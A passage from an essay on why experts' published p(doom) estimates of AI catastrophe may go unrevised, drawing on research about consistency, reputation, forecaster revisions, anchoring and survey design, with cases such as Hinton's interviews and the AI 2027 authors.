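But some speakers, including Hinton and Christiano, have told people not to take such numbers too seriously. Salamon and Rayhawk list similar precautions among their possible defences, such as avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to retract and warning people that you often change your mind. Christiano should therefore be freer to revise his estimate than someone who has built a public identity around a number.

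But people can stick even to numbers they gave casually. In a third experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked 32 students in a questionnaire how much of an imaginary €15 they would give to charity. The students said €4.27 on average. When they received a real €15 a little later, about two-thirds of them gave exactly the amount they had named. Their average donation was €5.38, compared with €7.63 among 32 students who hadn't answered the question. The first answer was hypothetical and didn't commit the students to anything, much like a p(doom) given on a podcast.

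The age of the commitments is a bigger difference. Most of the laboratory commitments were only minutes old, while some p(doom)s are more than three years old. *Cached Selves* cites one longer case, in which Freedman and Fraser got homeowners to display a tiny road-safety sign. Two weeks later, 76% agreed to put a large, ugly one in their yard, compared with 19% of homeowners who hadn't had the earlier request. Over three years, the pull might fade as the speaker forgets the number, or grow as they repeat it.

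Even if people repeated themselves over a longer period, we couldn't tell whether they still believed what they had said or were just staying consistent with it. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* reports that most witnesses made the same decision at a second lineup as at the first. Among those who picked someone both times, confidence ratings at the two lineups were also correlated, at 0.77 and 0.82 in two experiments. Commitment to their first choice could explain this, but so could recognising the same face twice.

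People also have a good excuse to change their minds about AI risk, because AI keeps changing. The number of peas in the bowl, by contrast, stayed the same, so giving a new estimate meant admitting that the old one was off. Falk and Zimmermann point out that when everyone knows circumstances have changed, sticking to an old position can look rigid or even stupid. A researcher can say that 20% was reasonable in 2023 and 40% is reasonable now, with little harm to their reputation.

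Salamon and Rayhawk also guessed that readers of forums like LessWrong might be less prone than average to some consistency effects, and added that someone could test this. Robins, at least, abandoned a very precise published number within a year.

Researchers could test the effect of publishing a number with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign people who work on AI either to publish a p(doom) under their own names or to write one down and erase it, then ask everyone for a new estimate a year later, once anonymously and once for publication. If those who published changed their estimates less than the others did, even anonymously, then publishing affected their beliefs. If they changed them as much as the others anonymously but less in public, then publishing affected only what they reported.

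## The reputational cost of changing a published estimate

Someone who has published a 20% estimate of AI risk can know that they now believe 40% and still tell a reporter 20%, because they expect to lose standing if they change the number. Colleagues may decide that the 20% was careless, opponents may quote the two numbers side by side, and journalists may write about the change of mind instead of the reasons for it. This expected loss of standing is the reputational cost of revision.

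Consistency pressure can affect people without their noticing, whereas someone who fears for their reputation knows their belief has changed and decides what to tell people. The effect on their reputation depends on the audience, because a revision that alarms a company's investors may win praise on a forum.

### What a revision reveals about a forecaster

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) gives the standard economic account of why people avoid revising. It models a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project as new information comes in. More able managers get more precise information. The market can't see the information or the ability, so it judges managers by how much their investments change from one period to the next.

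The same reasoning works for forecasters. Take two honest ones who start from the same conventional guess and get one noisy reading of the truth each year. The able forecaster's readings are typically off by 0.5, and the weaker forecaster's by 2, in units where the conventional guess is typically off by 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution and both people apply Bayes' theorem, the average squared size of the nth move is v / ((v + n − 1)(v + n)), where v is the squared error of a reading. The square roots give the typical moves:

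| | Able forecaster | Weaker forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate, distance from the conventional guess | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| First revision | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Second revision | 0.18 | 0.31 |

An able forecaster has good reason to trust their first reading of the evidence, so they move far from the conventional guess at the start and have little to correct later. A weaker forecaster stays closer to the conventional guess at first and is still revising their estimate two years later.

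An informed observer will take a bold first estimate as a sign of ability, and a large later revision as a sign that the earlier estimates were poor. Forecasters can anticipate this, so a newcomer exaggerates, giving a first estimate further from the conventional one than their information supports, while an established forecaster revises too little. The newcomer has no reputation invested in the conventional estimate, but an established forecaster who makes a large revision is admitting a mistake.

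If this applies to p(doom), it affects the first number as well as the later ones. Someone who wanted to seem perceptive when a journalist asked in 2023 had a reason to give a more extreme figure than they believed, whether high or low, and then a reason to stick to it. Their private belief might not have matched the number they gave then or later. But a guess on a podcast is only loosely comparable to a manager's investments, and many people who gave a p(doom) had long-established reputations.

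Changing one's mind can also improve a reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, modelled an adviser who reports twice on whether a project is good or bad, after which everyone learns the truth. Mediocre advisers' first reports are no better than a coin toss, so their two reports would conflict half the time if they were honest. If smart advisers are right 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time later, their honest reports would conflict 34% of the time. Mediocre advisers therefore have a reason to hide conflicts by repeating their first report. If they hide 60% of them, they change their minds in public 20% of the time, less often than honest smart advisers, so a change of mind becomes a sign of talent.

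In Li's model, changing a report makes an adviser look better than repeating it when a great deal depends on accuracy, as in wars and major economic reforms. Being right twice is then rewarded so highly that mediocre advisers risk repeating their first report, while smart ones follow their better information. When less depends on accuracy, consistency looks better. If the mediocre advisers' information improves faster than the smart ones', both kinds repeat their first report so often that the second becomes useless, and a restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

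The stakes in AI risk are high enough for Li's argument. But the advisers in the model who keep repeating a mistake get caught when the truth comes out, and a p(doom) is much harder to prove wrong. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to judge the people who had said 1%. Repeating an out-of-date p(doom) is therefore safer for a person's reputation than repeating an out-of-date opinion about a company's profits.

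### Evidence from forecasters who revise

Economists have tested whether forecasters revise too little. A forecaster who uses all available information shouldn't be able to predict their own next revision, because anyone who expects to raise a growth forecast next month has a reason to raise it today. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one rise tended to be followed by another. A researcher who revised this way might respond to a jump in their belief from 20% to 40% by announcing 25%, then 30%, then 35%.

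*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions that four major forecasters and the consensus made between 1978 and 1982. New information took time to reach the forecasts. The forecasters may have disliked making large, rapid changes because these look inconsistent, or they may have been slow to notice news or doubted it at first, so the delay doesn't show that they were hiding anything.

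Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found a different pattern among professional inflation forecasters, who changed their forecasts infrequently but by a lot when they did. Their model includes a fixed cost of making any revision. For a public p(doom), this might be the trouble of explaining the new number. Someone who faces it won't announce that they have gone from 20% to 24%, but will announce a change once the gap between their public and current estimates becomes embarrassing. If they repeat 20%, that suggests the gap is still too small to prompt an announcement, but the gap needed to prompt one could be quite large.

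Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested whether forecasters distort their numbers to look able. If they did, their forecasts should lean towards the patterns typical of accurate forecasters. For example, a weak forecaster who knew that the best ones rarely made big revisions would avoid big revisions too. The forecasts instead leaned towards the patterns of people with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and thought that psychological explanations fitted better.

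Tetlock's political experts also seem to have deceived themselves more than their audience. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These answers, plus their confidence in their own view, determine how much that confidence should change afterwards. For example, an expert might be 80% confident in their own view, and give an outcome a 20% chance under that view and a 60% chance under the rival one. If the outcome happens, their confidence should fall to 57%.

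Experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. Many said that they had almost been right, that they had only got the timing wrong, or that something unforeseeable had interfered. People who understood politics through one big idea resisted the most. Tetlock had promised the experts confidentiality, so fear of public embarrassment can't explain much of this, although some may have wanted to look good to him.

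There's also evidence that forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, studied 22 series of forecasts from two surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. They checked whether revisions predicted errors. A forecaster has overreacted if, for example, growth usually falls short of their new forecast after they raise it. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 of the 22 series, and the result was significant at the 5% level in eight of these.

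The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22. This can happen even if every forecaster overreacts to the news they see, because each sees some information that the others don't. If one forecaster in ten hears important news and overreacts while the other nine don't move, the average still moves too little. So sluggish averages aren't evidence that individual forecasters are reluctant to revise.

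Bordalo and colleagues also looked for signs that forecasters were smoothing their revisions to protect their reputations. Smoothing should make forecasters underreact even when they forecast the current quarter, but they mostly overreacted there too. They overreacted both in the survey that published their names and in the anonymous one, where bold forecasts couldn't improve their reputations.

Four of the forecasts appear in both surveys, which allows a rough comparison of how often people left their numbers alone from one quarter to the next:

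| Forecast | Unchanged, anonymous survey | Unchanged, named survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real GDP | 2% | 5% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 15% | 17% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 10% | 13% |
| AAA corporate bond rate | 8% | 12% |

Named forecasters left their estimates unchanged slightly more often in all four cases, as we would expect if revising an estimate did a little harm to a forecaster's reputation. But the surveys had different participants, covered different periods and were conducted at different times of the quarter, and any of these differences could explain a gap of two to four points.

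Economists haven't settled whether individuals overreact or underreact to news. In *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, Fuhrer found that individuals significantly underreact, using one of the same surveys along with a European survey of professionals and an American survey of consumers. Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction after accounting for how far each forecaster had been from the consensus.

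None of this supports the idea that experts generally hide their changes of mind. Even in the named survey, at least 83% of forecasters changed those four numbers in a typical quarter. But economists in a quarterly survey are expected to submit a new number, and hardly anyone treats it as an admission of error. People who have published a p(doom) have no such schedule, so they have to choose when to announce a change, and the announcement can become news.

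### How the press treated AI 2027's authors

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, made one announcement that did become a story. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems learn to improve themselves and, in one ending, kill everyone by mid-2030. The authors later lengthened their timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

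A timeline and a p(doom) are different estimates. Someone who moves superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 might lower their p(doom) because the world has longer to prepare, or leave it unchanged because they doubt the world will use the time. Kokotajlo's most widely listed p(doom) is 70% to 80%, from April 2025, and the change in his timelines doesn't show whether he would still give that figure. The episode does show how people react when a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe revises any estimate.

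The new forecast moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He added that the authors already had timelines longer than 2027 when they published it.

Some coverage made the new forecast sound like a retraction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling" and suggested that everyone could "reel in the panic". TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. According to Inc's headline, Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but in the scenario humanity died out three years later. The Irish Examiner's headline was about a delay to humanity's destruction, although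 the article noted that the new forecast gave no date for that.

The AI Futures Project felt it had to respond with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which complained of "substantial errors" in the articles and asked readers not to assume that the articles represented the project's views. A researcher who watched this might reasonably conclude that a careful revision leads to mocking headlines and a week spent correcting them.

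On the other hand, the authors kept their audience. They published another update in April 2026, and in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed their next essay, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios noted that Vice President JD Vance had read their first essay. Any damage to their standing from the revision didn't stop a major outlet from taking their next idea seriously.

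People can also revise an estimate without announcing it. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) describes how the economist Paul Samuelson handled a 1961 forecast of when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Later editions of his textbook kept the analysis but pushed the date back, and by 1980 it was between 2002 and 2012. Samuelson didn't acknowledge the earlier misses and offered little comment beyond remarks about bad weather. Someone who gave a p(doom) of 20% in one interview could similarly say 40% in a later one and hope that nobody looks up the old number.

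### Pressures that push one way

How much a revision hurts someone's reputation usually depends on its direction. The head of a campaign to slow down AI can raise their p(doom) and please nearly everyone who supports them, but lowering it would give their opponents something to quote. For an investor who has spent years mocking AI doomers, raising the number is the riskier change.

Employees of AI companies who give a higher number face the awkward question of why they still work there. Someone who resigns, as Coxon did, no longer has to answer it, and might even need a high number to justify leaving. Fear for their careers can also keep people from giving any number. Robins once took government officials' silence to mean that they saw no great danger, but now suspects that some of them feared talk of extinction would hurt their political careers.

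It's harder to say whether a share offering pushes estimates up or down. A high p(doom) makes the company's product seem extremely powerful, which is why some people took Hubinger's post for marketing. But it also gives investors reason to fear that the product might kill them, and governments a reason to regulate it. A chief executive with reasons not to raise or lower an estimate may find it easiest to repeat the old one.

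When the pressure has a clear direction, a restatement is stronger evidence against one kind of change than the other. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an observer thinks there's a 50% chance that a campaigner's belief is unchanged, a 25% chance that it has risen substantially, and a 25% chance that it has fallen substantially. Suppose also that the campaigner would repeat the old number with probability 0.95 if the belief was unchanged, 0.3 if it had risen, and 0.8 if it had fallen.

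After a restatement, the probability that the person's belief is unchanged rises from 50% to 63%. The probability of a hidden rise drops from 25% to 10%, but the probability of a hidden fall only changes from 25% to 27%. So when someone who campaigns on AI risk repeats a high number, it's decent evidence that they haven't become much more worried, but hardly any evidence that they haven't become less worried. The reverse is true for someone like Andreessen.

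### People who revised in public

Plenty of people have changed a published p(doom) anyway. The last column shows how much each revision multiplied the odds of doom.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (around 2021) | Above 80% (December 2023) | At least ×16 |
| Scott Aaronson | About 2% (March 2023) | 5% to 50% (October 2026) | ×2.6 to ×49 |
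| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% (2023) | 70% (September 2025) | ×1.6 |
| Robins | 3.38% (2025) | 17.42% (2026) | ×6 |

Hendrycks made the clearest large change. Lists of p(doom)s show that his figure rose from around 20% to 80% in two years, but they don't include his reasons. His 80% is now among the older figures in circulation, even though he has shown that he is willing to change his number drastically.

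Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave an estimate of 2% while he was on leave at OpenAI. He explained that this was the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. By October 2026 he had left OpenAI, and his estimate was 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. He said this covered all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Some of the increase must come from the broader question, so it isn't clear how much more worried he had become.

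Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, changed his estimate by ten percentage points. That falls short of doubling the odds, so the standard in the earlier worked example would count his belief as unchanged. He gave the new number anyway, which suggests that he doesn't much mind revising his estimate.

Robins gave the fullest explanation, including what was wrong with the adjustments that had kept the earlier figure so low. One adjustment treated AI risk as another failed prophecy about the end of the world, which Robins decided was a bad comparison because most of those prophets had no connection to the relevant science. Robins also called the old reasons for deferring to AI developers and government insiders "incredibly politically naive".

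The one adjustment that survived was for superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Robins gave their median of 0.88% a weight of 60% and the estimate from Robins's own arguments, 42.22%, a weight of 40%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

Robins had given the superforecasters a weight of 80% the year before. Keeping that weight in the new formula would have produced an estimate of about 9%. Robins admitted that the new weight of 60% was largely arbitrary, so about half of the new headline number depends on a judgement about how much to defer to others.

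Robins published a precise number, then a year later told the same readers that the method behind it had been badly wrong. This is close to the opposite of what Prendergast and Stole would predict. On forums where people pride themselves on updating, such an admission can improve someone's standing. Changing an estimate can also entertain an audience. When the streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) to 5% during a debate in February 2026, the programme advertised the change in its title.

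All of these people became more worried, or at least gave higher numbers. That may be easier in front of an audience that already takes AI risk seriously. But one forum author went from about 5% to 1% and spent roughly half an hour writing up the reasons, which included public hostility to AI and the spread of revenue across many companies. The author called this a change of "vibes" and warned that it might be very wrong. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why those reasons added up to that drop, and asked to hear more. This was a mild penalty for becoming less worried, though it may not be the usual one.

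### What this means for those who haven't revised

These cases show that some people are willing to revise their published estimates, but not how many. To estimate how often people whose beliefs have changed repeat their old number, an observer would need to count those who changed their minds and kept quiet, but they look the same as people who never changed their minds. Ten well-known revisers could be nearly everyone whose belief changed, or a tenth of them.

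Robins and Mowshowitz, who openly revised their estimates, are also unusual. They write at length for readers who expect to see their reasoning, and no company's share price depends on their conclusions. Their openness suggests that others who write for the same forums could revise with fairly little damage to their reputations, but it is much weaker evidence about Amodei or Musk.

Someone's own record is more useful. If an observer thinks a person with Mowshowitz's habits would repeat an outdated number only 20% of the time, instead of the 60% in the earlier example, a restatement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75. An observer who started at 50% would then be 83% confident that the belief was unchanged, compared with 61% for someone under strong pressure. Hendrycks's record is less helpful than it looks, because he raised his estimate, which suits someone who runs an AI safety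 organisation. It suggests he would tell people if he became much more worried, but not that he would tell them if he became less worried.

A restatement can also be better evidence of unchanged belief if it includes a reaction to a recent development. On September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the pseudonymous developer of the speech generator 15.ai wrote that their p(doom) was below 1% and hadn't "changed much". They called a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "awesome", but said they didn't really buy the doomsday hype around it. Someone hiding a change of mind could have written that too, but they would have had to think of a recent development and make up a reaction to it, which takes more effort than agreeing that their p(doom) hasn't changed.

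## Interviewers who quote the earlier number

People can most easily agree that their p(doom) hasn't changed when the interviewer has just read it out. On December 27, 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor, told him that his estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

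Javid guest edited the programme that day, and BBC Radio 4's *Bonus: Sir Sajid Javid guest edits Today* gives AI as his main theme.

### One answer, two stories

"Not really" means Hinton's estimate was about the same as before. But the range he gave next runs from the interviewer's number to twice that number. Then "if anything" seems to accept Javid's remark, although it's a very weak form of agreement.

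Reporters mostly described an increase. Macao News (2024) wrote that Hinton had "upped" his prediction from 10% to as much as 20%. Common Dreams, whose report also appears as the Consumers' Association of Penang's *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*, wrote that he believed the chances were growing. The Greek outlet Proto Thema also reported that the chances had increased, but then quoted Hinton as saying he had "not particularly" revised his estimate.

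Both stories can be right, even if only a doubling or halving of the odds counts as a change. If Hinton's earlier estimate was 10% and his real estimate is now the bottom of his new range, also 10%, it hasn't changed. At the middle of the range, 15%, the odds are about 1.6 times what they were, which still counts as unchanged. At the top, 20%, they are 2.25 times what they were, which counts as a change.

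The direction of the supposed change came from the question. If Javid had asked about a one-in-five chance instead, Hinton could have given the same answer, "Not really, 10% to 20%", and Javid could have told him that his estimate was going down. The next day's headlines might then have reported that Hinton had become less worried about AI.

The interviewer may also have started from an incomplete version of Hinton's view. *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, in The Hans India, reported that Musk had said at the Abundance Summit nine months earlier that he would "probably agree with Geoff Hinton" and put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%. If Musk was describing Hinton's view fairly, Hinton already had a range in March 2024, and the BBC interviewer quoted only the low end of it before Hinton restated the full range.

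That would explain "not really" better than a doubling does. It isn't certain, because Musk was speaking loosely, and "if anything" leaves room for a small increase. The exchange still looks more like a restatement than a revision, but it's weak evidence of unchanged belief because Hinton had just heard the number he was restating.

Accounts of Hinton now usually mention that he raised his AI risk estimate. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (October 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that he first gave a figure of about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later.

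### What Hinton said to other interviewers

Hinton often expresses his view in terms that fit a much wider range than 10% to 20%. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from three weeks before the *Today* programme, he said "We really don't know" and called people equally crazy whether they said that everything would be fine or that AI would inevitably take over.

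He made the same point with numbers in April 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told CBS the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that almost all experts could agree on that. He then narrowed the range to "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess". Scribner reported that he used that phrase again with CNN in 2026.

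If Hinton is confident only that the probability is between 1% and 99%, he has little reason to revise his guess when new evidence arrives, or to defend it. When an interviewer quotes the guess back to him, he doesn't have to make a new one.

People who repeat his range sometimes quote only one end. In June 2025, The Diary Of CEO described its podcast *Godfather of AI* (2025) as explaining why there was "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. Someone who read that after the BBC interview and then saw a headline about 10% in September 2026 might think Hinton's p(doom) had doubled and then halved.

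The September 2026 headlines came from another BBC interview, on *Newsnight*. The interviewer's question included Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted this correctly, but also reported that he had given a probability of *over* 10%, although the "over" came from the question.

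Agreeing that someone else's number is reasonable is also different from producing it. Hinton might have accepted 5% or 25% too. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports that he ruled out 1% as silly, so listeners learned that he considered 10% reasonable but not 1%.

In the same interview he described a large change of mind about timing that his percentages don't reflect. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten years away or less.

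By then the number's critics included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who said it was based on neither science nor research. In a *Guardian* interview that 凤凰网 reported in October 2026, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He explained that you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning.

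This explanation makes Hinton's restatements less informative. If the number is meant to show people that the risk is serious, 10% to 20% works as well for someone who privately believes 40% as for someone who believes 15%. He has separately given a figure above 50% as his own view before he allows for what other people think. He also told the *Guardian* that you lose your audience once you start talking about moral obligations to AI systems, so he clearly considers how listeners will react to a claim.

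In November 2026, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him, without mentioning a number, whether there was really a chance that AI could exterminate mankind. He said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

| Interview | Number already in the conversation | Hinton's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBC *Today*, December 2024 | His own earlier one in ten | "Not really, 10% to 20%" |
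| CBS, April 2025 | Musk's figure, which Hinton brought up | "Sort of 10% to 20%" |
| BBC *Newsnight*, September 2026 | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Channel 4 News, November 2026 | None | "A significant chance" |

Four interviews can't show that the numbers in the questions caused the numbers in the answers. Kennedy asked whether there was a chance, which people would more naturally answer with a word than a percentage. But the two BBC interviews don't show what figure Hinton would have given unprompted in late 2026.

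### Hinton agrees with Musk, who agrees with Hinton

When Hinton gave CBS his 10% to 20% estimate, he said he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Thirteen months earlier, Musk had given the same range and presented it as agreement with Hinton.

VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) had already mixed up who was agreeing with whom when it reported Musk's remarks from the summit and wrote that Hinton agreed with him. By September 2026, Axios was listing the two men's figures next to each other in support of Hubinger's, and a reader would naturally count them as two estimates.

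Hinton's range of 10% to 20% and Musk's agreement with it count as fewer than two independent sources. Under the formula from Clemen and Winkler, two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent sources. If Musk adopted Hinton's range, the two count as exactly one. Counting them as one is probably too harsh, because Musk has his own AI company, has worried about the subject for years, and might not have endorsed a range of 60% to 70%. His agreement is some evidence that he finds 10% to 20% plausible, but much weaker evidence that he would have arrived at those numbers without Hinton.

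The agreement between Musk and Hinton also gives each man a reason to keep giving the same number. A reporter who asks one of them for his number can mention that the other's is the same. If either man's belief changed, he would have to depart from both his own earlier number and a famous person's to say so.

### Why a number in the question matters

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of a number already mentioned on a later estimate. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then gave their own estimate. The median was 25% among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce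 the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it in the right direction, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 for those who saw them in ascending order. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there.

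"Do you still think it's one in ten?" has almost the same form as the question about the wheel. The person answering compares their belief with a given number and then gives their own.

The wheel results also give a rough idea of how much a quoted number might shift an answer. The two anchors were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so the answers moved by about 36% of the difference between the anchors. Suppose a researcher who once said 10% would now say 40% if someone asked without mentioning a number. If an interviewer quoted the old figure and it had the same proportional effect, the researcher would answer 0.64 × 40 + 0.36 × 10, or about 29%.

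That is well below 40%, but still clearly higher than 10%. Anchoring of this strength can hide all of a small change in belief but only part of a large one. Someone who now believes 40% would repeat exactly 10% only if something besides anchoring also influenced them, such as a wish to look consistent.

Quoting the earlier number can have a larger effect when the published estimate is a range. If someone has said 10% to 20% and now believes 25%, a reminder of the middle of that range would pull their answer to about 21%. Most people would round that to 20% and say that they hadn't really changed their mind.

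An earlier number may influence Hinton less than the wheel's number influenced people guessing about the United Nations, because he has thought about AI for decades and most of them had presumably never thought about their question before. But everyone could see that the wheel's number was arbitrary. A researcher's old p(doom) is their own expert estimate, so they may rely on it more, and to some extent they should.

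### Percentages and odds

The public's answers about extinction can depend enormously on how someone asks. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and included examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

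For extinction caused by AI, the median went from a few percent to 1 in 30 million.

The second version changed two things at once, and either could be responsible. The first is the format. Most people answer a percentage question with a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. Someone who just means "very unlikely" will probably write 1% or 2%. If asked to fill in the X in "1 in X", the same person could write a million, or almost as easily a billion.

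Second, the examples could have worked as anchors. A person who reads about lightning strikes has a tiny probability in mind before answering. The examples also suggest that extinction belongs with freak accidents, whereas a person who sees no examples might compare it with a war or a pandemic.

To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. If odds without examples gave a median near 1 in 30 million, the format would be enough to explain the drop, and if percentages with examples gave that median, the examples would be enough. The format and the examples probably work together, since odds make it easy to write a very small number and the examples suggest how small it should be, but comparing the two original versions can't confirm that.

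It also can't show which median is closer to what people believe. Many respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one.

People who have discussed p(doom) for years should be much less sensitive to how a question is formatted. When the BBC asked Hinton about a one in ten chance, he answered in percentages without apparent confusion. But nearly every interviewer asks these people for a percentage, and many mention a famous estimate of 10% or 20%. If that pushes answers up or down, it does so in a similar way each time, so the answers will look stable partly because the questions are similar.

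### What surveys do about forgotten answers

Statisticians who interview the same people repeatedly have to decide whether to remind them of their last answer. Reminding them is called dependent interviewing, and the main argument for it is that people who aren't reminded often report changes that never happened.

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, used to ask people to describe their work from scratch each month. Polivka and Rothgeb (1993) report in *Redesigning the CPS Questionnaire* that the survey then put roughly 40% of workers in a different detailed occupation from one month to the next. When interviewers instead read out last month's description and asked whether it was still right, the figure dropped below 10%.

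Far fewer than 40% of Americans change occupation in a given month, so most of the apparent changes must have come from people describing the same job in different words, or from clerks classifying the same words differently. But some people do change jobs, and it's easier to say "yes, that's still right" than to describe a new one. We can't tell from the drop from 40% to under 10% how many real changes disappeared along with the false ones.

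*The Impact of Questioning Method on Measurement Error in Panel Survey Measures of Benefit Receipt* (Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues, 2012) compared people's answers about welfare benefits with government records and found that reminders made people less likely to leave out benefits they were receiving. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because there is no independent record of what someone like Hinton believes.

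Interviews about AI risk involve the same trade-off. Christiano's number varies from day to day, so a reporter who asks for it without quoting his earlier number could easily report a change of mind that didn't occur. Quoting the earlier number first would prevent that error, but it might also hide a real change.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers have changed their beliefs. The percentages in the first two rows are again illustrative.

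| | Old number not mentioned | Old number read out first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged people who give a different number | 30% | 5% |
| Changed people who give a different number | 90% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a restatement, in favour of "unchanged" | 7 | 1.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a revision, in favour of "changed" | 3 | 10 |

Without the reminder, 42 researchers give a different number, including 24 who haven't changed their minds. With it, 14 give a different number, including four who haven't changed their minds. But ten researchers who have changed their minds repeat the old number with the reminder, compared with two without it.

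Reminding someone of their earlier number makes a revision more convincing and a restatement less so. If a reporter reads out someone's old 10% and the person says "no, it's 40% now", listeners should take that very seriously. If the person says it hasn't really changed, listeners learn much less than if the person had come up with 10% unaided.

Reporters can get most of both benefits by first asking for a number without mentioning any, then reading out the old one and asking the speaker to explain any difference. Survey researchers call this reactive dependent interviewing, because the reminder comes only after the new answer. On the *Today* programme, Hinton could have said "10% to 20%" first. The interviewer could then have told him that people usually quoted him at 10%, and he could have said whether he had become more worried or whether they had always left out half of his range.

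Leaving out the earlier number works less well with someone as famous as Hinton, who is unlikely to need reminding of it. Reporters would probably learn more by asking him what he would have to see to go above 20%, and whether any of it has happened since they last spoke.

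## The same percentage as an answer to different questions

Asking Hinton what would push him above 20% helps only if he and the reporter agree on what the 20% is a probability of. The question "What's your p(doom)?" doesn't specify the outcome, the deadline, whether to assume that someone builds a very powerful AI, or whether to adjust for other people's views. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that the estimates are hard to compare, but still ranks them from highest to lowest alongside other risks, including Russian roulette and shark attacks.

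### Extinction, takeover and other bad futures

In April 2023, Christiano answered several versions of the question in *My views on “doom”*, which he wrote largely because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows how most of the smaller figures add up.

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
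| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from deaths without one, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

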